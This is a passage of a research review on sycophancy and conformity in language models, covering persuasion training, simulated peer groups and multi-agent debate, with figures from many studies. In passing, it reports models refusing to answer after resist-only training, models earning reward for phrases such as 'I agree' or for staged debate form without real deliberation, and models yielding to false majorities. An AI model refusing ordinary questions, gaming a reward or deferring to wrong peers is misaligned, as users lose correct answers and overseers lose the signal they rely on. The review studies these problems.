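Resist-only training produced the lowest misinformation rate, 15.13%, but it damaged the model, which answered only 43.87% of trivia questions correctly before anyone challenged it. In some runs, the model learned to refuse to answer, which probably lowered the misinformation rate too, because a model that refuses can't adopt misinformation. Unchallenged accuracy also varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 27.8 points, compared with 2.5 for balanced training. In the debates, the resist-only model was slightly worse at keeping right answers than the model with no added training.

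The harm from one-sided training is clearer in the smaller models. With resist-only training, Llama-3.1-8B kept the right answer in 54.67% of the relevant debates, up from 27.11%, but adopted a right answer in only 19.44%, down from 59.23%. Balanced training raised the rate of keeping right answers to 61.73% and left the rate of adopting them almost unchanged at 60.21%. For Mistral-7B, balanced training raised the rate of keeping right answers from 25.28% to 53.00% and lowered the rate of adopting them from 65.60% to 59.23%, a drop about as large as the variation between runs.

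Across the three models, balanced training raised resistance by 26 to 35 points with little or no drop in accepted corrections. None of the immediate-answer prompts came close to this. These rates differ slightly from resistance and receptivity as defined earlier, because the debates came from two other small models and the tested model might not have given the challenged answer on its own. A model may abandon another model's mistake more easily than its own.

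Balanced training also lowered the small models' accuracy before the "Are you sure?" challenge, from 61.60% to 54.70% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 53.53% to 50.03% for Mistral-7B.

### A strong model with a weak teammate

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then had Llama-3.1-70B discuss 1,000 trivia questions with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B after each had answered separately. Without added training, the pair's accuracy was 8.7 points lower when the strong model went first than when the weak one did. The model that went first was also the first to respond to the other's answer, so the strong model faced pressure first and often gave in. This gap was 82.1% of the difference in accuracy between the two models working alone.

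Balanced training of the strong model raised the team's average over both orders from 71.7% to about 74%, and it mattered much less which model went first. When the trained model went first, it ended only 2.1 points below the strong model's solo accuracy. The weak model now improved through discussion without dragging the strong one down, but an operator who could tell which model was stronger would have gained little by using the team instead of that model alone. After accept-only training, much of the order effect remained. The resist-only model derailed the discussions by always disagreeing and sometimes refusing to answer.

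On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of common-sense reasoning, balanced training also made the pair's accuracy depend less on which model went first. The untrained pair averaged 78.5% with the weak model first and 73.2% with the strong one first. With balanced training, the pair averaged 77.7% and 78.5%, respectively. The training removed the penalty for the worse order but didn't improve on the untrained pair's result in its better order.

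### Choosing the more plausible answer

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B, after balanced training, would keep its answer or adopt the other agent's. They used six features: how varied the model's sampled answers were, the probability it gave to each of the two answers, how confident each speaker sounded, and whether the proposed answer was right. The predictions were correct 96.36% of the time. Only the two probabilities were significant predictors, with equal and opposite weights, and using them alone was almost as accurate (95.91%).

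The trained model apparently picks whichever answer it rates as more likely, and how sure the other speaker sounds has little effect on its choice. This works because the more plausible answer is usually right, and a model can often recognise a right answer that it failed to produce. In terms of the earlier threshold account, balanced training seems to give the model's own preference more weight relative to the influence of other speakers.

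How much this explains depends on when Stengel-Eskin and colleagues measured the probabilities, which they don't specify. If the model had already read the other agent's argument, the finding is nearly a truism, because the probability of an answer just before the model speaks should predict what it says.

The effect of a false majority on the trained model depends on how plausible the majority's error is. Peers who all say that Earth has the shortest day should have little effect, but peers who all say Saturn might well persuade it, because Saturn's day is only slightly longer than that of Jupiter, the correct answer. Real models are likely to share plausible errors like the one about Saturn.

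The misinformation test offers some evidence for this worry. One of its question sets comes from TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. After balanced training, Mistral-7B adopted the false answer to these questions 55.22% of the time, up from 31.12%, and Llama-3.1-8B did so 44.83% of the time, up from 32.79%. The increase for Llama-3.1-8B is uncertain because its results varied widely between runs. Both models adopted less misinformation on every other set in the test. Llama-3.1-70B improved even on TruthfulQA, perhaps because it has enough knowledge to rate the misconceptions as less plausible.

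Comparing plausibility also limits which errors unexplained votes can correct. A model's solo answer is normally the one it already rates most likely, and it will drop that answer only if the conversation makes another seem more likely. An argument can do this by giving good reasons, whereas the only evidence from four unexplained votes is that they agree.

### Later attempts to train both abilities

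In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B on written appeals. One version learned only to refute misleading appeals, while the "Holistic" version also learned to accept correct ones. They tested both on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and on safety questions from SALAD-Bench. The figures are the percentages of answers that changed after three rounds of persuasion.

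| | Original model | Resist-only | Holistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro: right answers abandoned | 96.65 | 6.57 | 73.54 |
| MMLU-Pro: wrong answers corrected | 98.74 | 14.35 | 89.44 |
| Safety: right answers abandoned | 94.16 | 0.67 | 13.98 |
| Safety: wrong answers corrected | 71.65 | 1.22 | 70.33 |

On safety questions, Holistic training brought gains with almost no losses, but on MMLU-Pro the trained model still abandoned almost three quarters of its right answers. The plausibility account would explain the difference. A model can often recognise an unsafe option from its wording, but this one answered only 37% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, so it had little basis for telling a good correction from a bad one. Even so, Holistic training raised resistance on MMLU-Pro by 23.1 points while lowering receptivity by 9.3, a much better trade-off than the one-sentence Reflection prompt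 achieved on MMLU.

Training a model to resist bad persuasion can also make it resist good persuasion, even when the two look different. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested this on four small models and four sets of questions. In one condition, a user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. In the other, the model received a reference note supporting the right answer. On one fact-checking set, training Llama-3.1-8B only to resist pressure cut yielding by 32.9 points, but it also cut the use of reference notes by 53.7 points. Training on both conditions helped, but in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, the two abilities still didn't improve together.

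The overlap also appears in models without this fine-tuning. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.90 between sycophancy and useful updating across open models, with and without prompts or steering against sycophancy.

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, trace the problem to training pairs that don't depend on whether the source is reliable. In their puzzles, the evidence gives the model some confidence p in one of two answers. A source then asserts the other answer and states that it is right with probability r. The model should switch only when r is greater than p.

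When the training pairs ignored r, putting more weight on updating made the model accept every source more often. Its acceptance of reliable sources rose from 0% to 97%, while its rejection of sources no better than a coin toss fell from 85% to 0%. Preference training on pairs that did depend on r raised the share of correct decisions from 64% to 84%. The training method also mattered, since supervised fine-tuning on the same preferred replies reached only 50%.

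The trained model relied on a source's own claim about its reliability, even when a separate audit contradicted it. A false majority could presumably exploit this by claiming to be 95% reliable.

### From one interlocutor to a majority

Each model in the persuasion experiments faced only one other speaker. The debates used for balanced training never include several speakers who agree, so we can only infer that the training would help against a false majority.

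Results in *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) give reason to doubt that training on two-party debates prepares a model to resist a false majority. Kumarappan and Mujoo tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions for which it gave the right answer a probability above 80%. It yielded 44.0% of the time when one user insisted on a wrong answer, and 75.75% when three named models argued for it and a closing line stated that all three agreed. Lengthening the single user's message to match barely changed the rate. With the names and closing line removed, the model yielded to the three arguments only 35.75% of the time, but adding back the line alone raised this to 81.00%. Most of the effect came from the explicit statement of unanimity, which a model trained on two-party debates has not practiced resisting.

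*Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a single factor may govern deference to a user and to a group. If so, training a model to defer less to one would probably make it defer less to the other.

The nearest direct test is *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on two-option questions. The majority appeared only as a statistic, in a line such as "90% of people choose X". It was right half the time, so always following it earned nothing on average. The model received a reward for each right answer, with a bonus for resisting a wrong majority but none for agreeing with a right one. It received a penalty for following a wrong majority or contradicting a right one.

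On 432 test questions from subjects outside the training data, accuracy after training rose from 70.1% to 83.3% against a wrong majority and from 83.8% to 91.9% with a right one. Some of this gain reflects better problem-solving, because accuracy with no majority also rose, from 77.0% to 84.4%. But the trained model still used the majority statistic, since its accuracy was 7.5 points higher with a right majority than with none. Even if it kept every right answer, it must have corrected at least 48% of its wrong ones to gain that much. On the smaller validation set, however, accuracy was lower with a right majority (78.3%) than with none (80.8%).

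Wang and colleagues also trained a version of the model on examples in which the stated majority was always wrong. When faced with a wrong majority, this version kept 84.2% of its answers, up from 63.6% before training. But when the majority was right, the share it kept fell from 90.4% to 71.2%, and its accuracy dropped. Training only on wrong majorities seems to have taught the model anticonformity.

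## Training with simulated peer groups

Wang and colleagues presented the majority only as a percentage in the prompt. Song and colleagues instead simulated a group of peers, each with an answer and a history with the model. They used this simulation, KAIROS, to test and train models. The study first appeared in August 2025. The published version has a new title, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*, and a more favourable summary of what reinforcement learning achieved.

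### How the peers are built

Song and colleagues tailor the simulated peers to each model. They first sample the model's answers repeatedly without peers to find the answer it gives most often and the wrong answers it tends to give. They measure its confidence by the spread of the samples.

Suppose a model that answers the earlier question about the planet with the shortest day picks Jupiter in seven of ten samples, Saturn in two and Earth in one. A peer can then behave in three ways:

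- A supporting peer gives the model's own answer, Jupiter.
- A peer that opposes with a plausible error says Saturn, which the model already half believes.
- A peer that opposes with an easy alternative names something the model finds unlikely, such as Mars.

When the solo answer is wrong, the easy alternative appears to be the right answer, judging by the results. Untrained Qwen2.5-14B corrected 67–73% of its mistakes when peers gave the easy alternative, but only about 14% when they gave the plausible error.

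Each test shows the model four earlier questions, followed by the current answers of three to six peers. A peer's rapport is the share of the earlier questions on which it agreed with the model, from 0% to 100%. A peer can therefore reach 100% by making the same mistakes as the model. In Weng and colleagues' Trust protocol, by contrast, the peers' earlier answers were correct.

Rapport still had a large effect on how easily peers misled Qwen2.5-14B. When peers gave a plausible error, the model kept 67.5% of its right answers if they had never agreed with it before and 54.0% if they always had. With the easy alternative, the share fell from 73.6% to 51.2%. The same increase in rapport raised the correction rate for the easy alternative by only 5.4 points.

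The test has 3,000 multiple-choice questions from nine datasets, covering reasoning, knowledge, common sense and creative problem-solving. Song and colleagues trained five models (Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B) on 10,000 examples from other datasets.

### The prompts, retested

Without any intervention, the five models averaged 55.0% accuracy alone and 51.2% with peers. They changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and Qu and colleagues found a shift in the same direction.

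Song and colleagues tried versions of the persona and reflection prompts that Weng and colleagues had introduced. The persona raised accuracy to 59.9% without peers but only to 52.4% with them. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, it nearly doubled Qwen2.5-3B's solo score, from 32% to 63%, but the score with peers was 34%, slightly lower than without the persona. The most likely explanation is that the persona led the model to work through the problems when it was alone but not when it could read other answers.

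Reflection lowered average accuracy with peers to 48.2%. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 52.3% to 55.3%, but Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 52.5% to 40.6%.

Larger models responded better to the persona. Song and colleagues later reported that models above 32 billion parameters lost 3.6% of their accuracy, in relative terms, when peers appeared, and that the persona removed this loss. For smaller models, the persona raised the loss from 5.7% to 11.3%.

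### How GRPO assigns credit

Each supervised fine-tuning example paired the history and the peers' answers with the correct reply. Reinforcement learning used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), where "group" means a set of replies the model writes to one prompt, not the group of peers.

Song and colleagues sampled eight replies per prompt. In the simplest version, a reply earns a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its advantage A is its reward minus the average reward of the set:

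A = r − r̄

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Many versions divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. A penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour.

Suppose the peers all say Saturn, and the model answers Saturn in six replies and Jupiter, the correct answer, in two. The average reward is 0.25, so each Jupiter reply has an advantage of +0.75 and each Saturn reply −0.25, and training strengthens resistance. If the peers had said Jupiter and the model's replies had been the same, training would have strengthened receptivity. Because a reward for correctness favours whichever response to the peers was right, nobody has to write the separate examples of resisting and accepting that balanced preference training requires.

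If all eight replies to a prompt are right or all eight are wrong, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The model therefore has to resist a false majority at least occasionally before training can make resistance more common.

### What training changed

The table gives percent accuracy without peers and then with peers, averaged over the nine datasets. The GRPO column shows the best setting, in which the training prompts included peers, the model reasoned freely, and it was rewarded for correct answers.

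| Model | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47.9 → 48.8 | 50.2 → 47.1 | 61.7 → 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.5 → 52.3 | 56.7 → 44.0 | 70.3 → 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.0 → 58.4 | 65.3 → 48.8 | 76.4 → 71.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.9 → 43.8 | 44.8 → 39.3 | 55.7 → 51.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.5 → 52.5 | 49.3 → 42.1 | 63.8 → 57.3 |
| Average | 55.0 → 51.2 | 53.3 → 44.3 | 65.6 → 60.7 |

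Supervised fine-tuning made every model perform worse with peers. It lowered resistance by 16.3 points and raised receptivity by 6.6. Together, these changes lower accuracy by about 5.6 points for a model with 53.3% solo accuracy, according to the formula given earlier.

GRPO brought resistance back to within a point of the untrained models' level and kept some of the gain in receptivity. It did not make the models more resistant than they were before training. Accuracy with peers rose by 9.5 points, but solo accuracy rose by 10.6, so most of the improvement came from the models answering questions better on their own.

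Some of that improvement may not come from training. The test prompt requires an answer in a fixed format "without any other information", so the untrained models apparently answered without reasoning first, whereas the GRPO prompt has the model reason before answering. Qwen2.5-14B's solo score on MATH-500 rose from 40% to 78%, and written reasoning alone could explain most of that gain. A fair comparison would include untrained models that also reason first, but Song and colleagues list no such condition.

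The averages also combine results from supportive and opposing peers. In the harder case, where peers give a plausible error, Song and colleagues report that GRPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's resistance from 54.0% to 57.7% and the share of wrong answers it fixed from 13.9% to 16.7%. Both gains are modest. It would be useful to run the trained models on the test that Hussain and Nielbo used for prompts.

### What supervised fine-tuning may have learned

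Supervised fine-tuning produced some large gains on easy cases. When peers supported a right answer, Qwen2.5-7B kept all of its right answers, up from 81.0% before training. When peers opposed a wrong answer with the easy alternative, Llama-3.2-3B corrected 94.5% of its mistakes, up from 44.1%. But when peers gave a plausible wrong answer, the trained model could perform worse than the untrained one.

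A model with about 45% solo accuracy had probably not learned to recognise the right answer 94.5% of the time. If the easy alternative is the right answer whenever the model is wrong, as the correction rates suggest, then the peers are right in both of the cases where training helped so much. A model that copied them would score 100% in both cases and fail when they gave a plausible error. The gains may therefore reflect regularities in how Song and colleagues scripted the peers rather than better judgment, though they do not test this inference.

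Copying can't be the whole explanation, though. If the three behaviours were equally common and peers acted together, the peers would be right on a third of the questions, whatever the model's solo accuracy. A model that only copied them would also be right on a third, but the fine-tuned models scored 44.3% with peers.

The datasets also have their own regularities. In MacGyver, one of the creative tasks, the model only has to judge whether a practical problem is solvable. There are two possible answers, so anyone who disagrees with a wrong answer must give the right one. On this task, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B scored 51% alone and 72% with peers. Retesting the same models with peers scripted by a different rule would show how much of what they learned carries over.

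### Peers in the training prompts

Song and colleagues also varied the GRPO training. Some runs included the simulated group in the prompts, while others used only the questions. Some models reasoned freely and were rewarded for correctness. Others had to stage an internal debate between labelled voices, such as a curious one and a sceptical one, and earned extra reward based on whether they used voices, how many distinct voices they used and whether the voices took turns. These are the averages for the five models.

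| Training prompts | Reasoning | Alone | With peers | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With peers | Free | 65.6 | 60.7 | −7.5% |
| With peers | Debate-style | 61.7 | 57.0 | −7.6% |
| Without peers | Free | 67.0 | 56.7 | −15.4% |
| Without peers | Debate-style | 61.9 | 53.4 | −13.7% |

The model trained without peers had the best solo accuracy, but when peers were present it lost about twice as much accuracy as the model trained with them. Both models were trained with reinforcement learning and used the same style of reasoning, so this difference is the study's strongest evidence that a model can learn something about handling a group. Teaching a model to solve problems is evidently not enough to stop a group from misleading it.

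Models trained with the debate format were less accurate both alone and with peers, perhaps because they were rewarded for looking deliberative as well as for being right. However, the two versions differ in both prompt and reward, so the table can't show which of these lowered accuracy.

Filtering the training data lowered accuracy with peers. After training with peers and free reasoning on unfiltered data, the three Qwen models scored 69.5% alone and 65.0% with peers. Training only on questions the model was unsure about left solo accuracy at 68.7% but reduced accuracy with peers to 56.5%. Training only on questions it tended to get wrong gave 68.2% alone and 50.8% with peers. One possible reason is that a model's first inclination is usually wrong on such questions, so training on them rewards it for abandoning that inclination and doesn't teach it when to keep it.

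### Whether robustness fell

According to the summary of the study's first version, models trained with the best GRPO setting were less robust than the untrained models, but parts of the text describe the two as comparable. In an appendix, the GRPO models do slightly better, with an average relative loss of accuracy among peers of 7.3%, compared with 7.7% for the untrained models.

That advantage comes from a mislabelled row. In the appendix's comparison, the figures for untrained Llama-3.1-8B are identical to the persona prompt's figures in the detailed results. With the correct figures, the untrained models' average loss is 6.6%, and GRPO does slightly worse than they do.

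The average loss in the first table is 6.9% before training and 7.5% after GRPO. The loss shrank for three models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.2-3B) and grew for two. "Comparable" is therefore the better description, because a difference of about half a point means very little when the five models moved in different directions.

The published summary of *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models* goes further than either description, stating that carefully configured GRPO improves both robustness and overall performance in smaller models. Yet Song and colleagues still report headline accuracies of 65.6% and 60.7% for the best setting, a relative loss of 7.5%, compared with a 5.7% loss for untrained models of up to 32 billion parameters. The second figure may cover more models, so the two losses aren't strictly comparable, but they hardly show an improvement. The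 claim does hold when the comparison is with supervised fine-tuning or GRPO without peers. The public code page, declare-lab's *KAIROS*, is labelled as belonging to the published paper but still has the older summary, which states that robustness decreased.

In the best setting, the trained model is more accurate with peers (60.7%) than the untrained model was alone (55.0%), though it is still more accurate without peers.

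### Rewarding agreement with the majority

Unlike KAIROS training, the method in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) does not need questions with known answers. Three copies of a model answer a question, read one another's reasoning and answer again. Training then treats the majority answer from the second round as correct, even if it is wrong.

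The methods tested were supervised fine-tuning on replies that reached the majority answer, GRPO with a reward for matching that answer, and two forms of preference optimization, DPO and KTO. KTO learns from replies marked individually as good or bad instead of in pairs. For Llama-8B on MATH, the majority was right 32.8% of the time before training. Accuracy rose to 34.1% with supervised fine-tuning, 45.9% with GRPO, 53.9% with KTO and 59.7% with DPO. The ranking varied by model, but supervised fine-tuning was again the weakest method in most cases.

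Including the peers' arguments in the training prompts helped here too, though less than in KAIROS. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, this raised the accuracy of the majority answer after debate by 1.4 to 3.2 points for three models.

This seems a dangerous way to train a model that may meet false majorities, because whenever the majority is wrong, training rewards the wrong answer and penalises a correct dissenter. For the smallest model, Qwen-2B, the majority was right on only 24.2% of MathQA test questions. If the training questions were similar, roughly three quarters of its training labels were wrong. Its accuracy still rose, to 32.6% at best. Samanta and colleagues found that training on true answers instead of majority answers made little consistent difference. With GRPO, Llama-8B scored 48.6% on MATH when trained on true answers and 44.8% when trained on majority answers. On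 GSM8K, the scores were 83.2% and 84.2%, respectively.

The gains probably came partly from the models learning to reason more concisely and finish their answers within the 256-token limit. For Qwen-2B on GSM8K, the share of replies with no readable answer fell from 13.8% to 0.6%. But the gains persisted when Samanta and colleagues removed the limit, so unfinished answers don't account for all of them.

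Unanimous agreement among the copies of Qwen-2B on GSM8K rose from 13.4% to 43.4%. The majority's accuracy rose by at most 13.5 points. Samanta and colleagues treat greater agreement as an improvement in itself, and acknowledge that the method could amplify a model's existing biases. They measure accuracy and agreement, which don't show whether a copy joined a correct majority or gave up a correct answer. A group that agrees more often can be more accurate overall and still produce more unanimous errors for the next model to read.

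### Rewards for paying attention to peers

Rewarding correct answers has a different weakness, because a model can earn the reward while ignoring its peers. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) reports that agents trained using GRPO, with rewards for correctness and well-calibrated confidence, stopped responding to one another's reasoning and wrote only a final answer. The remedy was an extra reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "but I think". However, a model can write "I agree" without weighing its peers' reasoning, much as KAIROS models could earn reward for the form of an internal debate.

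Zhou and colleagues reward the skill more directly, by scoring whether the model identifies its most reliable peer from the peers' past answers. This score rose steadily as they trained Qwen 3-4B and Qwen 3-8B. On MMLU-Pro, most of the models they tested identified the best peer more than 90% of the time. On the harder GPQA questions, frontier models of the time, such as DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, did so more than 85% of the time. The two small Qwen models did so 40% to 52.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four peers.

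## Groups of live models instead of scripted peers

The peers in KAIROS and in most of the prompt tests never change their minds, and many give no reasons. In a live debate, every peer is a running model that argues for its answer, reads the other arguments and may revise. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained pairs of models that debated this way, but each model faced only one other speaker. Larger live groups show how often false majorities form without a script, and whether argument breaks them up.

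### Agents inside a wrong majority

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, gave teams of three or four models logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. Each model first worked alone to assign every character a role. The models then took turns arguing about one character's role at a time, and each could revise its answer. A vote decided the final roles.

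A model that began a round in a correct majority finished with the right answer more than 97% of the time. When they began in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right answer in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5-mini in 30.0%. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6% of cases in one of its teams.

Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that majority pressure suppresses correction. But a model in a wrong majority has made the mistake itself, so it has no right answer to give up. These rates measure how often it corrects an error it shares with others, which is closer to receptivity than to resistance. In a team of three, at most one teammate could have been arguing for the right answer. The result closest to resistance is that models in the minority were more likely to keep a right answer than to give up a wrong one.

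To find out what distinguished the successful agents, Wu and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate the soundness of each argument. Agents that followed highly rated arguments, whether their own or a teammate's, ended up right more than 90% of the time, while those that didn't were generally right less than 55% of the time. This suggests that weighing arguments well helps, but the comparison is partly circular. A rater that can solve the puzzle will tend to rate arguments for the right answer higher, so an agent that follows highly rated arguments will usually be right.

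With debate, the share of four-character puzzles solved rose from 17.3% to 69.3%, and the share of eight-character puzzles from 3.3% to 36.0%. However, the debating models could also rework the puzzle one character at a time, and no team did that without debate, so the gains can't be attributed to debate alone.

### Debate compared with private revision

In *The Cost of Consensus*, ten copies of a small model answer a question, revise their answers over further rounds, and then vote. In peer debate, each copy reads the other nine's answers and shortened reasoning. In isolated self-correction, each copy gets the same request to revise but sees only its own previous answer. A noise control adds solutions to unrelated problems to test whether extra text alone does harm.

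The questions came from GSM-Hard, a set of school math problems with large numbers, and from five difficult MMLU subjects. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns describe individual agents in the debates.

| Questions and model | Debate accuracy | Noise accuracy | Self-correction accuracy | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 6.9 | 18.8 |
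| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 70.0 | 10.7 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 10.9 | 8.0 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 12.9 | 18.9 |
| MMLU, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 14.8 | 17.7 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 21.4 | 15.8 |

Debate did worse than self-correction in every row, though the two Llama differences could be due to chance. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. On GSM-Hard, Qwen did better after reading solutions to unrelated problems than after reading its peers' solutions.

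A length limit may explain much of Ministral's 70.0%, the most alarming figure. Replies on GSM-Hard were limited to 350 tokens, and the final answer came after the reasoning. If the published token counts cover the ten replies of the last round, as the prompt lengths suggest, replies averaged about 338 tokens in debate and 253 in self-correction. Many debaters probably reached the limit before they answered. On MMLU, where the limit was 1,024 tokens, Ministral abandoned only 14.8% of its right answers.

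A larger study found weaker evidence against debate. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, ran 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro, each among three copies of the same model. They counted collapses, where a right majority became wrong, and corrections, where a wrong one became right. In the 6,525 debates among locally run models, keeping every group's first vote would have prevented 251 collapses but lost 804 corrections. Keeping the first vote is therefore better only if a collapse is more than 3.2 times as bad as a missed correction.

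Private revision is a fairer comparison for debate, because it lets each agent improve its answer. In 12 follow-up settings, it scored 1.44 to 4.81 points below debate when ties counted as wrong. Without discussion, three agents often end up in a tie, each with a different answer. When Li and colleagues instead gave ties the accuracy of a random pick among the tied answers, private revision ranged from 1.62 points below debate to 0.38 above it. *The Cost of Consensus* broke ties among its ten agents by confidence, which may be one reason private revision looked better there.

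In the follow-up, groups of reasoning models still lost some right majorities and corrected some wrong ones. At low reasoning effort, groups of gpt-oss-20b lost 43 of 1,384 right majorities and corrected 78 of 488 wrong ones. At medium effort, they lost 33 of 1,491 and corrected 49 of 402.

The better argument for keeping answers separate is that debate produces more unanimous errors. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with private reflection over the same number of rounds in three open models. Debate gained about one point of accuracy over a vote on independent answers in two models and less in the third. But it raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 points compared with reflection. The next person or model to read the output then sees a false majority that the debate produced. If the answers stay separate, the reader can at least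 see from a split vote that the answer is in doubt.

### Answers that change without any peers

Qu and colleagues' models changed some answers even when their peers said only that they were unsure. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this instability without peers in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. They had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions separately. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again under three conditions, starting from the same first answer each time. It saw no peer answers in the first condition, the other four copies' answers in the second, and those answers with their reasoning in the third.

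The copies changed 37.0% of their answers when they saw no peers, 46.9% when they saw peers' answers, and 50.6% when they also saw peers' reasoning. Of the 2,436 changes made after seeing answers alone, 960 (39.4%) met a strict test for conformity, in which the copy kept its answer without peers but switched to a peer's answer with them. The test relies on one private retry, so some answers that stayed the same might have changed on a second.

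The published counts imply that about 1,918 first answers were right. After seeing peers' answers, the copies switched 501 of these (26.1%) to a peer's wrong answer. In the control, where they retried privately without seeing peers' answers, they abandoned 452 (23.6%). A study without this control could have reported the whole 26.1% as yielding. But the peers' real influence is larger than the 2.5-point difference suggests, because their answers made the copies abandon some right answers they would have kept and keep some they would have abandoned. Of the right answers the copies kept in the private retry, they switched 20.1% to a peer's wrong answer after seeing peers' answers.

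The same control could lower or raise the measured benefit of a mitigation. Suppose a model loses 30 of 100 right answers when wrong peers are present and 12 when it tries again without peers. An instruction to think independently cuts the first figure to 15, which appears to halve conformity. If the instruction also cuts the losses without peers from 12 to 5, the part due to peers has fallen only from 18 to 10, and the rest of the gain comes from the model abandoning fewer right answers in general. If the losses without peers stay at 12, the part due to peers has fallen from 18 to 3, and the instruction works better than reported. Distinguishing these cases requires a no-peer retry both with and without the instruction.

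Wording alone can affect how often models change their answers without peers. On GPQA, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. The differences between models are even larger. On MMLU-Pro questions where copies of the same model disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers without peers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. This problem most affects two-round tests such as BenchForm's Reflection. It is less serious for Hussain and Nielbo's prompts because models mostly switched to the peers' exact answer, which instability alone wouldn't produce.

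Hao and colleagues found that a full exchange of reasoning improved the group's final answer no more than private reconsideration did. Over all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 76.22% of the time at first and 77.35% after either one. The exchange used 57% more tokens.

### Telling live agents to stand firm

Hao and colleagues also tested instructing each agent not to change its answer merely because others disagreed, and to switch only if it had a concrete reason why its first answer was wrong and another was better. Hussain and Nielbo's Anchored Reconsideration used a similar instruction, but its agents could see their first answer and write out their reasoning.

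Hao and colleagues first tested the instruction on 294 correct answers at high risk of harmful conformity. It cut the share that agents abandoned for a peer's wrong answer from 52.7% to 39.1%. Because all the original answers were correct, holding firm could not reduce accuracy in this test.

They then applied the instruction without knowing which answers were right, as an operator would have to, choosing the 20% of answers that a statistical model rated most likely to change to a peer's. On these 1,040 answers, the instruction prevented about 15 switches from right to wrong, about 22 from wrong to right, and about 57 from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points, with an interval from −3.5 to +2.0. The trade-off seen with immediate-answer prompts remained when models had live peers and wrote out their reasoning.

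In *Free-MAD*, Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn agents that some peers may be adversarial and tell them to change their answer only if they see a clear sign of their own error. They also replace the final vote with a score for every answer given during the debate. An answer gains points when an agent adopts it and loses points when an agent drops it, and later rounds count for less.

Cui and colleagues report higher accuracy on eight benchmarks with a single round of debate. The scoring changed too, so the gain can't be credited to the instruction alone. They also warn that the instruction can make models stubborn and less accurate on simple tasks, and they offer a version that keeps the scoring but drops the instruction.

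### Hiding who said what

Most debate prompts label which previous answer is the agent's own and which came from its peers. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) removed only these labels. They ran five copies of a model, had each copy read one peer's response, and looked at the cases where the copy and its peer disagreed.

With labels, Qwen2.5-32B adopted the peer's answer to medical questions 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2% of the time. Without labels, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%. An agent that wrote A and reads B then sees the same two answers as a copy that wrote B and reads A. It can't favour its own answer, so resistance and receptivity should be roughly equal, whatever the quality of the model's judgment.

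Choi and colleagues report that the rate of abandoning right answers for wrong ones fell by 64.3% and the rate of correcting wrong ones by 14.9%. Both figures are relative changes, so they don't show how many corrections were lost. One can roughly reconstruct the actual rates by assuming that nearly every disagreement was between a right answer and a wrong one, and that the agent held each equally often. On that assumption, resistance rose from about 32% to 76%, while receptivity fell from about 92% to 78%. That is a far better trade-off than any instruction to stand firm has achieved, presumably because the label had made the model more likely to defer regardless of what the peer said.

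The benefit depends on the model. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, the model deferred too much to its peers, and in the other two it favored its own answers too much. Mistral-7B, for instance, was biased toward its own answers on school math problems, and hiding the labels halved that bias.

A false majority is also a harder case than one peer, because four answers still match after the names are removed. Hiding the labels could even do harm, since Kumaran and colleagues found that a visible first answer protected Gemma only while Gemma treated it as its own. Batra and colleagues found that the same text influences an agent differently when the prompt attributes it to that agent. An operator would need to test the effect of hiding labels on the model in use.

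### Overruling the vote

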